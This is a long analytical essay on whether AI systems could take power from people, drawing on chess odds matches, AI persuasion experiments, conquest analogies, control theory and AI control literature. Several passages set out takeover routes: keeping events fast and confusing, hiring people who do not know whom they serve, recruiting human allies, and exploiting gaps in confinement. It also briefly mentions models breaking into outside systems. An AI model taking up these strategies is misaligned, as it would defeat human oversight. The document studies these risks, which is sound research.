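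Coordination can help a small group control a much larger one. Around 1900, the Indian Civil Service had about a thousand senior officials, most of them British, in a country of nearly 300 million people. They had the support of an army and a very large number of Indian clerks, soldiers and policemen. The British could govern with so few of their own people because they were organised and their opponents, for a long time, were not. A group of AI agents might have a similar advantage over people who cannot agree on what to do about it, although current groups are still bad at work that requires their members to constantly adjust to one another.

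### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. In practice, the holder would have to be able to defeat all its rivals combined, which is much harder than being stronger than any one of them. Napoleon, for example, was defeated after most of Europe joined forces against him.

A lead is decisive only if it is in something that wins contests, such as weapons or control of communications, rather than in test scores. It also has to last until the leader can use it, so rivals must be unable to copy or steal its source before then. They must also be unable to retaliate so severely that victory isn't worth having. A country with nuclear missiles on submarines can deter an enemy with far better scientists. The leader also has to be willing to act. The United States was the only country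 with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Its arsenal was small for most of that time, though, so its lead may never have been decisive.

A head start gives a larger advantage when progress is faster. If a capability doubles every d months, a project that is L months ahead has 2^(L/d) times the capability of its nearest rival. METR measured a doubling time of 3.6 months for the length of software tasks that AI can complete. At that rate, a three-month lead is a 1.8-fold advantage and a one-year lead is a tenfold advantage. Nobody knows how much power a tenfold lead on software tasks would bring. It might help a great deal in an attack on computer networks but very little in a war over territory.

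Machines could satisfy premise 4 by winning a long series of smaller contests, over markets or computer systems for example, even if no single machine had a decisive strategic advantage that let it defeat everyone at once. But anyone who predicts a sudden takeover by one system has to explain how it would gain that advantage before others noticed and responded.

### Chess with missing pieces

Chess separates skill from resources unusually well, because both sides normally start with the same pieces and an organiser can take some away. Chess players have Elo ratings, which estimate their skill from past results. Counting a draw as half a point, a player who is rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of

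1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 400 Elo points gives an expected score of 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91 points per game, and a lead of 800 gives 1 / (1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. The best chess engines are so far ahead of the best human players that an even match is no longer interesting. Yudkowsky and Soares have this kind of defeat in mind when they compare superintelligence with a chess program.

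In a contest with a new AI system, people would start with nearly all the resources. Chess matches at odds, in which the engine starts without some of its pieces, are therefore a better comparison than even matches. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a November 2025 event where a special version of the open-source engine Leela played without one of its rooks. Its opponents ranged from good club players to an international master, the title below grandmaster. They each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played at blitz speed on a home computer, in up to 12 games at once.

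Leela won 18 games, drew eight and lost five, scoring 22 points out of 31, or 0.71. The formula predicts that score for a player rated 155 points above the opposition. The opponents' average rating was 2,166, so without a rook Leela performed like a player rated 2,321. Everyone who beat it played with at least 97 per cent accuracy, as measured by another engine, while some people lost with 90 to 92 per cent.

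The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who helps to run the odds project, estimates that at this speed a player rated about 2,400 would break even if Leela started without a rook, and one rated about 2,600 would break even if it started without a knight. The top engines are rated around 3,600 on lists based on games between computers. If that figure carried over to games against people, which is doubtful, a missing rook would cancel out about 1,200 points of skill. From an equal start, a player with a 1,200-point advantage has an expected score of 0.999 per game.

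People do much worse when they have less time. In blitz games, Leela without a rook scored 39 wins, 11 draws and nine losses against grandmasters from the world's top 50. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, lost by 14 to 2 when Leela had no knight and by 9.5 to 4.5 when it had no rook. He did draw a match of even faster games when it had no queen. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that another grandmaster, Awonder Liang, scored one win, seven draws and six losses against Leela without a knight, and won none of the ten faster games. Joel Benjamin, who had hours to think, did better at the same odds. Blass's *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) records that he led 4 to 3 with one of the eight games left, so at worst he drew the match.

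Skill also cannot overcome every disadvantage. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong player to come out ahead over 30 blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen and the human gave up only a knight. Several grandmasters failed. Jeffery Xiong, among the world's best blitz players, lost more games than he won on the first day but finished with a score of 20 to 14. He said earlier practice against Leela without its queen had helped.

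Results against volunteers probably overstate the engine's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who keep winning get bored and stop, while those who keep losing stay to try again, and that people play too fast because Leela does. The Jerusalem result is more trustworthy because there was prize money and supervision.

Leela overcomes its handicap by exploiting human weaknesses. Lichess, the website where most of these games take place, explains that Leela avoids exchanging pieces, even when this makes its position objectively worse, because people often make mistakes in complicated positions. A machine competing for power could likewise do well by keeping events fast and confusing, and people would benefit from slowing them down.

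The comparison with chess omits a lot, including some advantages people would have. Chess players can't bring in more pieces, change the rules or unplug the opponent. They also can't consult another engine, which would help them exploit almost any of these handicaps easily. Kaufman said in advance that he wouldn't give the prize to anyone he suspected of consulting one. In a real contest, people could use their own AI systems, provided those systems were on their side.

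Chess also leaves out advantages that an AI could have in a real conflict, such as copying itself, hiding its actions and persuading people on the other side to defect. But an AI can practise chess millions of times with complete information, and nobody can rehearse taking over a country in that way. The odds matches therefore show that a large advantage in skill can make up for a substantial lack of resources, but we can't use them to calculate how much extra intelligence would offset a given military disadvantage.

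### How persuasive AI systems are

Persuasion is the route to power that researchers have tested most directly. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) reports the largest set of experiments, in which 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked to one of 19 language models for an average of nine minutes. The models tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Averaged across versions of the experiment, the conversations moved people 9.4 points further than a control group on a 100-point scale of agreement. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, and those who had started out opposed 26.5 points.

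Larger models were only a little more persuasive. Using ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points, and tailoring the arguments to the person added less than half a point. Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but this also made them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent otherwise. A month later, people who had talked to GPT-4o still showed roughly 40 per cent of the original change in their views.

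These experiments did not show whether AI was more persuasive than a skilled person. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and none of the 275 people tested in the first two studies did better than the average AI.

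The researchers then let 43 of the debaters study the AI that had beaten them, which reduced its lead to 4.1 points. When they instead slowed the AI to the debaters' typing speed and made its messages as short as theirs, the lead disappeared. The AI had been writing 294 words in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. It seems to have won by writing faster and at greater length, rather than by understanding better what moves people. Human persuaders are still at a disadvantage, because nobody is required to slow an AI down.

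After five to ten months, the effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of talking to a person had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. People were also bad at telling true claims from false ones. Whether they thought a persuader had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

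A power-seeker gains more from changing what people do than from changing what they say they believe. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found, in studies of 14,779 people in the United Kingdom, that a conversation with an AI averaging seven minutes raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, rather than from converted opponents. In the contest with canvassers, AI also persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to charity. Both are small actions, so these results are weak evidence of whether an AI could persuade a general to disobey orders.

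In all these studies, the researchers paid people to take part in the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot looked for natural openings to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single open attempt at persuasion moved opinion in a different group by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

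The main obstacle was that the subject seldom came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, 40 per cent of the group never had a conversation that mentioned it. If the whole effect came from the other 60 per cent, their views moved by about 0.057 standard deviations, still less than a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. Passing remarks evidently persuade much less than sustained argument. The comparison somewhat understates the hidden approach's relative effect, though, because Velez and his colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, before it could fade.

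This is good evidence that a chatbot could not quietly change a whole population's politics within a few weeks. It is weaker evidence about an agent that needs help from only a few people. Such an agent could look for someone who already sympathised with it, or who wanted money, and talk to them for as long as that person liked.

### Elephants, high IQs and the Manhattan Project

Grace doubts that intelligence is an overwhelming advantage in general. Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for trustworthiness also bring power, and an intelligent newcomer may have none of them. Someone who starts with more power may be able to use it to stay ahead of someone cleverer.

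Her first example is that elephants do not rule gnats. Like the case of chimpanzees and mice, it shows that cleverness is not enough to bring power when individuals don't pool it, and elephants would have little to gain from ruling gnats anyway. Gnats' large numbers and fast breeding protect them. Software would have the same advantage in a contest with people.

Differences in intelligence also matter less among people than one might expect. Grace cites estimates that someone with an IQ of 130 earns very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ, and notes that Mensa, the high-IQ society, is not a major force in the world. One reply is that human minds are much alike, so the comparison covers only a narrow range. She answers that the range is wide in some fields, since the best and worst chess players are about 2,000 Elo points apart. A better reply is that even a brilliant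 person has one body and an ordinary working day, so the estimates don't show what someone who could work in a thousand places at once would earn.

Grace notes that the Manhattan Project took 100,000 people, and concludes that a machine somewhat cleverer than one person should not be expected to produce better weapons than a whole society can. She is surely right about a single machine. Her argument does not cover a collective of 100,000 copies, and she accepts that AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. But most of the Manhattan Project's workers built or ran its factories, and copies of an AI model could replace the physicists long before they could replace the construction crews.

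Some tasks also leave little room for improvement, or what Grace calls headroom. No machine can beat a careful person at noughts and crosses, and a superintelligent designer could not make a much better fork than the ones people have. Other tasks are too chaotic for intelligence to help much. If small errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring today's weather ten times more precisely extends the useful forecast by less than a week. Wars and elections may be similarly chaotic, so an elaborate plan to take over a country could go wrong for reasons no planner could foresee.

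The best reply, which she partly makes herself, is that an agent in a competition needs only to do better than its opponent, and it can keep gaining from improvement for as long as the opponent keeps improving. An agent can also cope with an unpredictable world by keeping several options open and changing its plan when something goes wrong. Limited headroom is a good reason to doubt stories in which a machine foresees every human move, but a machine might not need that much foresight to win, since people have won many wars with little of it.

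Her strongest objection is that society can withhold rights and property from AI systems, including the right to vote, own companies or keep what they earn. If a machine's earnings go to its owners, the machine doesn't get richer, however good it is at its job. People may also prefer to employ other people or use simpler tools when they can't tell whether a machine is trustworthy.

Such restrictions could slow a machine down, but they work best against machines that obey the law. The models that broke into outside systems in 2026 did not need legal rights to do it. A machine could also use property that belongs to a person or a company, as human criminals do. Grace herself describes a world in which machines have no rights but speak so movingly about their suffering that people may hand them power. The commercial pressure that turned tools into agents also gives owners a reason to let them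 sign contracts and spend money.

Whether AI systems could take over the world depends partly on the amount of machine thinking as well as its quality. Grace says that AI systems whose combined ability was slightly greater than John von Neumann's probably could not do so, while systems as capable as a million modern civilisations probably could. That seems right, so her objections are strong against the first machine to outperform a human expert but become weaker as the number of machines grows.

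### People with tools and machines without hands

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that power, the ability to change one's environment, is what matters, and that people have gained it mainly through technology while their brains stayed much the same. They therefore think AI should be compared with people who also have AI, not with unaided people, and they see no useful sense in which a machine is more intelligent than people with AI. They think society can let AI become more capable while still restricting its power.

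They think chess is a misleading example because it rewards fast calculation unusually heavily. In most important work, they expect people with good tools to be close to the limit of what anyone could achieve. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Experiments since then have shown AI beating trained people at persuasion in text, but these results do not refute the prediction, because agreeing with an argument about policy or donating a few pennies hardly goes against anyone's interests.

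Tools help people only while a person still adds something to the work. At chess, a grandmaster using a top engine does best by accepting nearly all of its moves. If the same becomes true of other kinds of work, two AI systems working together will do better than a person working with one. People would also have to trust their tools. If the tool is a copy of the AI system they are trying to resist, it may have the same faults or side with that system. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is convincing about present systems and about any future in which people keep reliable AI of their own, but it assumes much that contradicts premise 5.

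Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, rejects the assumption that superior calculation would give a machine unlimited physical power in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). A data centre can't mine copper, repair its own cooling system or defend itself against someone with bolt cutters. To act independently of people, a machine would need robots, a supply of energy and an industry to maintain them.

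The usual reply is that a machine can get people to do the physical work for it. Heads of state do not personally fight their wars, and a machine with money and an email account could hire people who never learned whom they were working for. This answers Mueller on influence, but it does not show that a machine could do without people altogether, since one that wrecked the human economy would soon have no electricity. For now, this physical dependence gives any machine that aims to keep running a strong reason not to destroy humanity, but much less reason not to take charge.

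### Cortés and Pizarro

Small groups have sometimes defeated large societies. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro took 168 men to the Peruvian town of Cajamarca and captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, who had an army of tens of thousands nearby. In a 2020 essay on these conquests as precedents for an AI takeover, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a modest advantage in technology and cunning can be enough for a small force to win.

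The Spaniards had a great deal of help. By the final siege of Tenochtitlan, they were a small minority in an army of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs. Smallpox had killed many of the city's defenders the year before, including the emperor Cuitláhuac. Cortés had fared badly without such help, and in 1520 the Aztecs drove him out of the city with heavy losses. Pizarro arrived at the end of a civil war between Atahualpa and his half-brother, and groups that resented Inca rule joined the Spaniards. Even so, the last independent Inca state survived until 1572.

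Kokotajlo answers the point about disease with a third case. Afonso de Albuquerque captured Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511 with small Portuguese forces, although the local people were no more vulnerable to European diseases than the Portuguese were to Asian ones. But Portugal held ports and sea routes, and never ruled more than a fraction of the surrounding mainland. The famous successes are also a biased sample, because failed expeditions are less well known. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men in 1528, and only four of them came back.

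These conquests are poor evidence that intelligence brings power, because there is no reason to think the Spaniards were more intelligent than the people they conquered. They had steel, horses, ships, and knowledge that their society had accumulated, including Cortés's example of seizing a ruler, which Pizarro followed. These advantages fit the idea that pooled intelligence matters most. The conquests are better evidence that newcomers can take power without large numbers if some members of the existing society want help against others.

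An AI system would not bring a disease like smallpox unless somebody used it to make one, but it would have many possible allies. The Tlaxcalans had sensible reasons to side with Cortés, since the Aztecs had been fighting them for decades. They kept some privileges under Spanish rule but lost their independence. A government or company could make a similar mistake by giving an AI system wide access to beat a rival.

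## What control over a more capable agent requires

A government that gives an AI system wide access to beat a rival presumably expects to be able to revoke that access. According to premise 5, this becomes harder as the system improves, because overseers lose the abilities they need to control it as the capability gap grows. Whether that is true depends on which abilities control requires. Overseers may need to understand a system's work to evaluate it, but they may be able to confine the system without that understanding, as a jailer can hold a brilliant lawyer without knowing any law.

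### Three accounts of control

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) says that people who write about losing control rarely define it. The paper defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Winning the lottery doesn't count as control, because nobody can do it reliably without cheating. Getting the sun to rise doesn't count either, because it would rise anyway.

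On this account, control requires four things. Whoever is in control must be able to set goals, and to replace them when they fail or no longer make sense. They need a working control loop, which is a repeated cycle of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. They also need requisite variety, meaning enough capacity to respond to whatever gets in the way. Finally, the parts of the system they rely on must have compatible aims. A delivery company, for example, has to choose where to deliver, keep track of its lorries, have spares for when they break down, and give its drivers a reason to arrive on time, such as a bonus.

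A wide capability gap threatens the control loop most directly. Chin and colleagues cite a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby that a good regulator needs a model of whatever it regulates. People may be unable to form a good model of a system much more capable than they are. But how good the model has to be depends on the goal. A thermostat, for example, needs to model only that heating makes the room warmer.

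In *Control Inversion*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) says "meaningful human control" requires that people can understand an AI system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions, and shut it down in an emergency. The phrase is older than his essay, and TU Delft's AiTech paper on meaningful human control, published in *AI and Ethics*, describes a use of it that aims to ensure some person is properly responsible for what a machine does. Aguirre's standard is stricter, because someone can be responsible for a machine they cannot stop.

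People could meet Aguirre's standard and still lose control as Chin and colleagues define it. If thousands of litigants use AI to fake evidence, each system may do what its user wants, but the courts can no longer reliably find out the truth. The reverse is also possible, since people might get what they want from machines they cannot direct. Premise 5 is about control over AI systems, but the conclusion is also about people's control of their own future, so the argument needs both accounts.

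*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) instead divides supervision largely by when it happens. Control prevents failures before or during a system's operation. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of policy, and detects failures, repairs the damage or gives people a reason to do better. For example, blocking an agent from the payroll system is control, while reading a log of what it did last night is oversight. An overseer in the sense of premise 5 may do both. Oversight can prevent harm only if somebody then exercises control, so it offers little protection against a mistake that nobody can undo.

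Control in this sense requires either limits set in advance or a person who can judge quickly enough what to allow. Having a person approve what the machine has already decided provides only "a veneer of human oversight".

### Control is not alignment

Aguirre thinks people often confuse alignment, which concerns what a system aims at, with control, which concerns what people can do about it. He points out that governments have put enormous effort into control systems for their most powerful weapons. They choose missile crews for loyalty, which is a kind of alignment, but still require an authorised order before a launch.

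Using both makes sense because neither is perfect. Suppose one AI system in ten has dangerous aims, and safeguards fail to stop one dangerous system in ten. If the two failures were independent, only one system in a hundred would cause harm. But a system with dangerous aims has a reason to look for gaps in the safeguards, so the true figure would probably be higher.

Control can also depend on alignment. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the economist Joshua Gans discusses a model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which a machine lets people keep its off switch because it shares their interests and thinks they may know something it doesn't. Gans notes that such a machine has no conflict with people in the first place. The off switch is therefore least reliable on a machine whose interests conflict with people's, which is the kind they most need to switch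 off.

### Ashby's law and the lock

Ashby, a psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics, the study of control and communication, published the law of requisite variety in 1956. In its simplest form, the law is based on counting.

Imagine a circular dial with 64 positions, numbered 0 to 63. A disturbance moves the pointer from 0 to any position, and an operator who can see where it went tries to return it to 0. The operator has eight buttons, which turn the pointer back by 0, 8, 16 and so on up to 56 positions. By choosing the right button, the operator can always bring the pointer to a position between 0 and 7. The 64 possible disturbances then lead to only eight outcomes.

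No other set of eight buttons could do better. A given button always moves two different starting positions to two different finishing positions, so it can bring only one of the 64 to any particular finish. Eight buttons can bring at most eight of them to the same finish, and 64 disturbances must therefore end in at least 64/8 = 8 different places. In general,

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

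To get the pointer back to 0 every time, the operator would need 64 buttons.

Extra buttons don't help an operator who can't tell what has happened. Suppose there are 64 buttons, but the display shows only which eighth of the dial the pointer is in. The eight positions within each eighth look the same, so the operator has to press the same button for all of them, and the pointer can end up in any of eight different places. Chin and colleagues similarly distinguish what a system could do from what it will actually do, and only what it will do counts towards requisite variety. Overseers with the power to retrain, restrict or replace an AI system gain little from these options if they can't tell which one the situation requires.

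A more capable AI system can do more things, so its overseers seem to need more responses and to tell its actions apart more finely. This is a good argument for premise 5 when people need an exact result, but a much weaker one when a coarse result will do. For example, if the pointer only has to finish in the lower half of the dial, two buttons are enough, one that does nothing and one that turns the pointer back by 32.

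A lock keeps a door shut whichever of thousands of wrong keys a burglar tries, and the owner doesn't need to know which one it was. Ashby's counting argument does not apply here because it assumes that different disturbances have different effects under the same response. Engineers use preset limits in much the same way. Manheim and Homewood give the example of fuel injector pumps, which work too fast for a person to supervise.

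People could also try to confine an AI system. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) mentions proposals to isolate one in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, or to let it answer only yes or no. The paper also notes that the most secure method might make the AI useless. A company that buys a coding agent wants it to read files, install software and use the internet, and each of these permissions gives the agent another possible way out of confinement.

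A lock also protects only the openings its designer thought of. The dial example has a fixed list of disturbances, but a capable opponent will look for one that isn't on the list, or for a mistake in the lock itself. Anthropic's security exercises were meant to have no internet connection, but a configuration error left them connected. Coarse limits are therefore the controls most likely to survive a large capability gap, provided people keep the number of openings small and check them carefully.

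### The slow chief executive

Aguirre asks readers to imagine a human chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the rate of a rapidly expanding company. To the executive, a company year feels like about a week. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, retells the story in his newsletter, *Import AI 435* (Clark, 2025). In his version, the staff mean well and nobody rebels, but they cannot wait for a boss who is so slow and so often absent. They find ways around the boss and move as many decisions as possible into the company itself.

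| Time for the chief executive | Time in the company |
|---|---|
| Ten minutes reading a memo | More than eight hours |
| Eight hours' sleep | Nearly 17 days |
| 7.3 days | One year |
| A 30-day holiday | About four years |

If each decision takes ten minutes, the chief executive can make 48 in an eight-hour working day. Fifty days pass in the company every 24 hours, so that is about one decision per company day, however many thousands of people work there. The chief executive can therefore approve only a very small number of important decisions individually.

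A constitution does better, because a rule such as "never sell customers' data" applies while the boss is asleep. But somebody has to enforce it at the company's speed, and the fast people it governs will also interpret it. If they find a loophole just after the boss goes to bed, they can use it for nearly 17 days before the boss wakes up. The rules also go out of date, since the company ages about a year for every week the boss lives through.

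Budgets need less interpretation. A bank can refuse a payment above a limit without knowing what the money is for, and setting an annual budget about once a week is manageable. Choosing the amount is harder, because the chief executive has to rely on the company's own account of what it needs. A spending limit also does little if the company can acquire resources that the bank doesn't know about.

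Shutdown is the form of control that requires the least understanding. Once the power is off, the company's speed no longer matters. But someone has to notice the problem in time, and an automatic trigger would work fast enough only if someone had specified beforehand what should set it off. Shutdown also becomes more disruptive as more people depend on what the company produces.

The first of Aguirre's five requirements to fail are understanding the system and overriding its decisions. People can still formally change its goals, just as a chief executive can announce a new goal to a company every morning, but checking whether the new goal has been adopted is much harder. The abilities to set boundaries and to shut the system down in an emergency last longest. Someone with only these two abilities can do little more than restrict the system or stop it, and cannot direct its work.

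The analogy may exaggerate the problem, because ordinary chief executives also approve very few of their companies' decisions. They can rely on auditors, lawyers and managers who work at normal speed, and the slow chief executive could appoint fast deputies. With AI, the deputies would presumably be other AI systems, so control would depend on whether people could trust those systems. Slowing the whole company to the boss's speed would solve the problem, but the company would lose 98 per cent of its speed.

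Loyalty is not enough to solve the problem either. Keep The Future Human, a website that presents Aguirre's work, describes a hypothetical AI loyally committed to the will of its creator, a potted fern. The fern may have left some notes, and the AI can ask it one question a week. However good its intentions, the AI has to make most decisions itself.

### Whether anyone can prove a machine safe

If people have to rely on limits set in advance, they will want proof that the limits will hold. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that no general method could provide such proof for a superintelligence. Their argument starts from the halting problem. Some programs eventually stop and others run for ever, and Turing showed in 1936 that no program can correctly predict which will happen for every program and input.

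1. Suppose that somebody has written a perfect harm checker. Given any program and any input, it always finishes, and it correctly reports whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I without affecting the outside world, and then, if T ever stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if T stops, and harms nobody if T runs for ever.
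4. Running the harm checker on the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops, and the same trick would work for every program and input.
5. Turing proved that this is impossible, so there can be no perfect harm checker.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program and could harm people. Under these assumptions, no checker could get the right answer in every situation the machine might face.

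The proof is sound, but it establishes less than the paper's title suggests. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge explained why in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The theorem is about arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, people have proved Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Engineers could also design an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. Even Yampolskiy, who doubts that anyone can control superintelligence, notes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the proof works only for arbitrary programs.

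Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They accept that researchers can verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but doubt that this helps with a machine whose input is the state of the world. They think a machine that could deal with epidemics or poverty would have to be too general for such methods. They also concede that an approximate checker might have an arbitrarily small error rate, which is a large concession because people already accept small error rates in aircraft and power stations.

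A checker could contain AI without being perfect if it rejected every program it failed to prove harmless. The theorem does not rule out such a checker, though it would reject some harmless programs too. It would be practical only if some useful AI could pass. Today's models probably would not, because their behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, and nobody knows how to write "harms people" as a precise mathematical property.

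A more promising approach is to prove something narrower about the software around the AI. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his earlier essay *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre proposes that a guarantee should consist of a probability and a reason to believe it. Engineers might prove, for example, that a person can shut the program down. They can already prove simple properties of short programs, and Aguirre expects AI-powered proof software to extend the method to much more complex programs and properties. The speed with which AI agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 2026 makes this more plausible than it was when he wrote the essay.

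Deciding what to prove is still difficult. A proof that a switch works does not guarantee that people will know when to press it, or that the machine won't persuade them not to. Aguirre accepts that people might in theory control a superintelligence if they verified it formally and expanded its abilities gradually, but he thinks developers would have to reverse nearly all their current priorities to do this.

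### Humans who serve ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asks how much good it would do for safeguards to work and a machine to do as people ask, if people could not understand the options. Nobody can give an example of an option that no human could conceive of, so he imagines humans who serve ants. These humans must do what the ants would want, judged by the ants' own concepts, not what humans think is good for them. Conitzer wrote seven short fictional memoirs by such humans, each working under a different arrangement.

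| What the humans do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Help with familiar tasks, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | They never study disease, and colonies die in an epidemic |
| Maximise their satisfaction from killing anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them next to the colonies |
| Study freely, but act only as before | They identify a deadly fungus, and colonies still collapse |
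| Only give the ants information | They can tell the ants where food is, but cannot explain infection |
| Act on their knowledge, but only in ways that ants recognise | They lead infected ants away, but may not use an antifungal |
| Anything that leaves the ants' way of life unchanged | They spread through the galaxy to protect the ants, which never leave Earth |
| Whatever the ants would want if they understood | A council debates what that is, and sends some ants off at close to the speed of light |

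The anteater farms are a familiar case of a badly specified goal, except that the ants could not have foreseen them or understood them afterwards. In several of the other memoirs, the humans limit themselves to what ants can understand, so ants die of a disease that humans might have stopped. The council, by contrast, can use everything humans know, but the ants no longer decide anything. Conitzer also doubts that there is any fact about what ants would want from space travel, since an ant that understood it would be a very different creature.

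He finds no completely satisfactory arrangement, though he does not conclude that aligning superintelligence is hopeless. He suspects that many researchers have in mind a more modest kind of AI, for which their methods may work well.

The memoirs understate the value of obedience. Ants with human bridge-builders are better off than ants without them, even if both die in the epidemic. People can also judge many results without understanding how they were achieved, as when a patient can tell whether surgery has relieved the pain. Obedience is worth much less when the results are hidden or take decades to appear, or when the best option is one nobody would have thought to ask for.

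Unlike ants, people can also learn from explanations. Conitzer considers the possibility that a superintelligence would understand each subject only about as well as a talented person could after a lifetime of study, in which case people could still contribute to decisions with enough help. He is sceptical, noting that physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century. But that example is only partly discouraging, because physicists can still test quantum theory and use it to build lasers. Time may be a greater obstacle than comprehension, since an overseer who needs years to understand a proposal is in the same position as the slow chief executive.

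### When a machine has the same problem

If a more capable agent is so hard to control, an AI that wants to build one should worry about controlling it too. Gans models this problem as a "jungle" economy, in which a stronger agent can take everything that weaker agents own. People have strengths between 0 and 1. An AI that wants only to make paperclips starts with a strength of 0 and can use resources to gain more. If every increase in strength brings in more resources than it uses, the AI keeps going until it is as strong as the strongest human and takes everything.

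Gans then adds two assumptions. An AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power. Whoever switches on an AI has a control problem if three conditions hold:

- the new AI has different interests from its creator;
- it wants more resources than its creator and everyone weaker hold between them;
- it is stronger than its creator.

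A specialist in gaining power would meet all three. It would take the paperclip maker's resources and use them to gain more power instead of making paperclips. The paperclip maker foresees this, so it never switches that specialist on. It does switch on research specialists, because they have no power of their own and it can withhold resources from them. The paperclip maker therefore stays weak and has to trade for whatever it wants, so Gans concludes that its existence cannot make people worse off.

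An obvious solution is to give the specialist the goal of handing over what it seizes. Gans replies that the specialist could never be sure it had finished and, since being switched off is irreversible, would keep gathering power in case it needed more. That is a reasonable worry, but the model assumes that betrayal is certain. Suppose the paperclip maker could make 100 paperclips by itself, 10,000 with a loyal specialist and none with a disloyal one. If it cared only about the expected number of paperclips, it would switch the specialist on even if the chance of loyalty was barely above 1 per cent, a risk that most people would consider insane.

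A larger gap, which Gans acknowledges, is that an AI might be able to improve itself directly and keep its original goals. It would then have no successor to fear, and the paperclip catastrophe would be possible again. He does not claim to know whether an AI could do this. Copying might also fall outside his assumptions, since an AI that runs more copies of itself becomes more powerful without creating a specialist stronger than itself. The copies might still disagree, as copies of current AIs do when they have different instructions, but none would start with an advantage over the others.

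The model also requires the AI to think ahead and act on its conclusions. People understand the control problem and are still building more capable systems, and a reckless AI might do the same. Gans's argument is most convincing for an AI that is cautious, cannot copy itself and has found no better way than people have to control a successor. If it had found a better way, it would lose its reason not to build a successor, and people would benefit from the discovery only if the AI shared it.

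## How weaker parties have supervised stronger ones

According to premise 5, overseers lose the abilities they need as the capability gap grows. For centuries, people have supervised others who knew more than they did, so the premise can be tested against that record. Hinton thinks the record is poor. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that at a November 2026 event in Toronto, Hinton said nature has few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. He compared people supervising superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult", except that the difference in intelligence could be much greater.

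Fortune (2025) reported the one exception Hinton allows, which is that a baby can control its mother. But a baby can't direct its mother in any useful sense. It gets food and comfort because she cares about it, and she will take it for a vaccination even if it objects. In the terms used here, the mother is aligned with the baby but not under its control. Hinton draws much the same lesson in Egan's *Godfather of AI* (2026), which quotes him as doubting that people can keep control by "just outthinking" machines, and as hoping instead to make machines that care about people more than about themselves.

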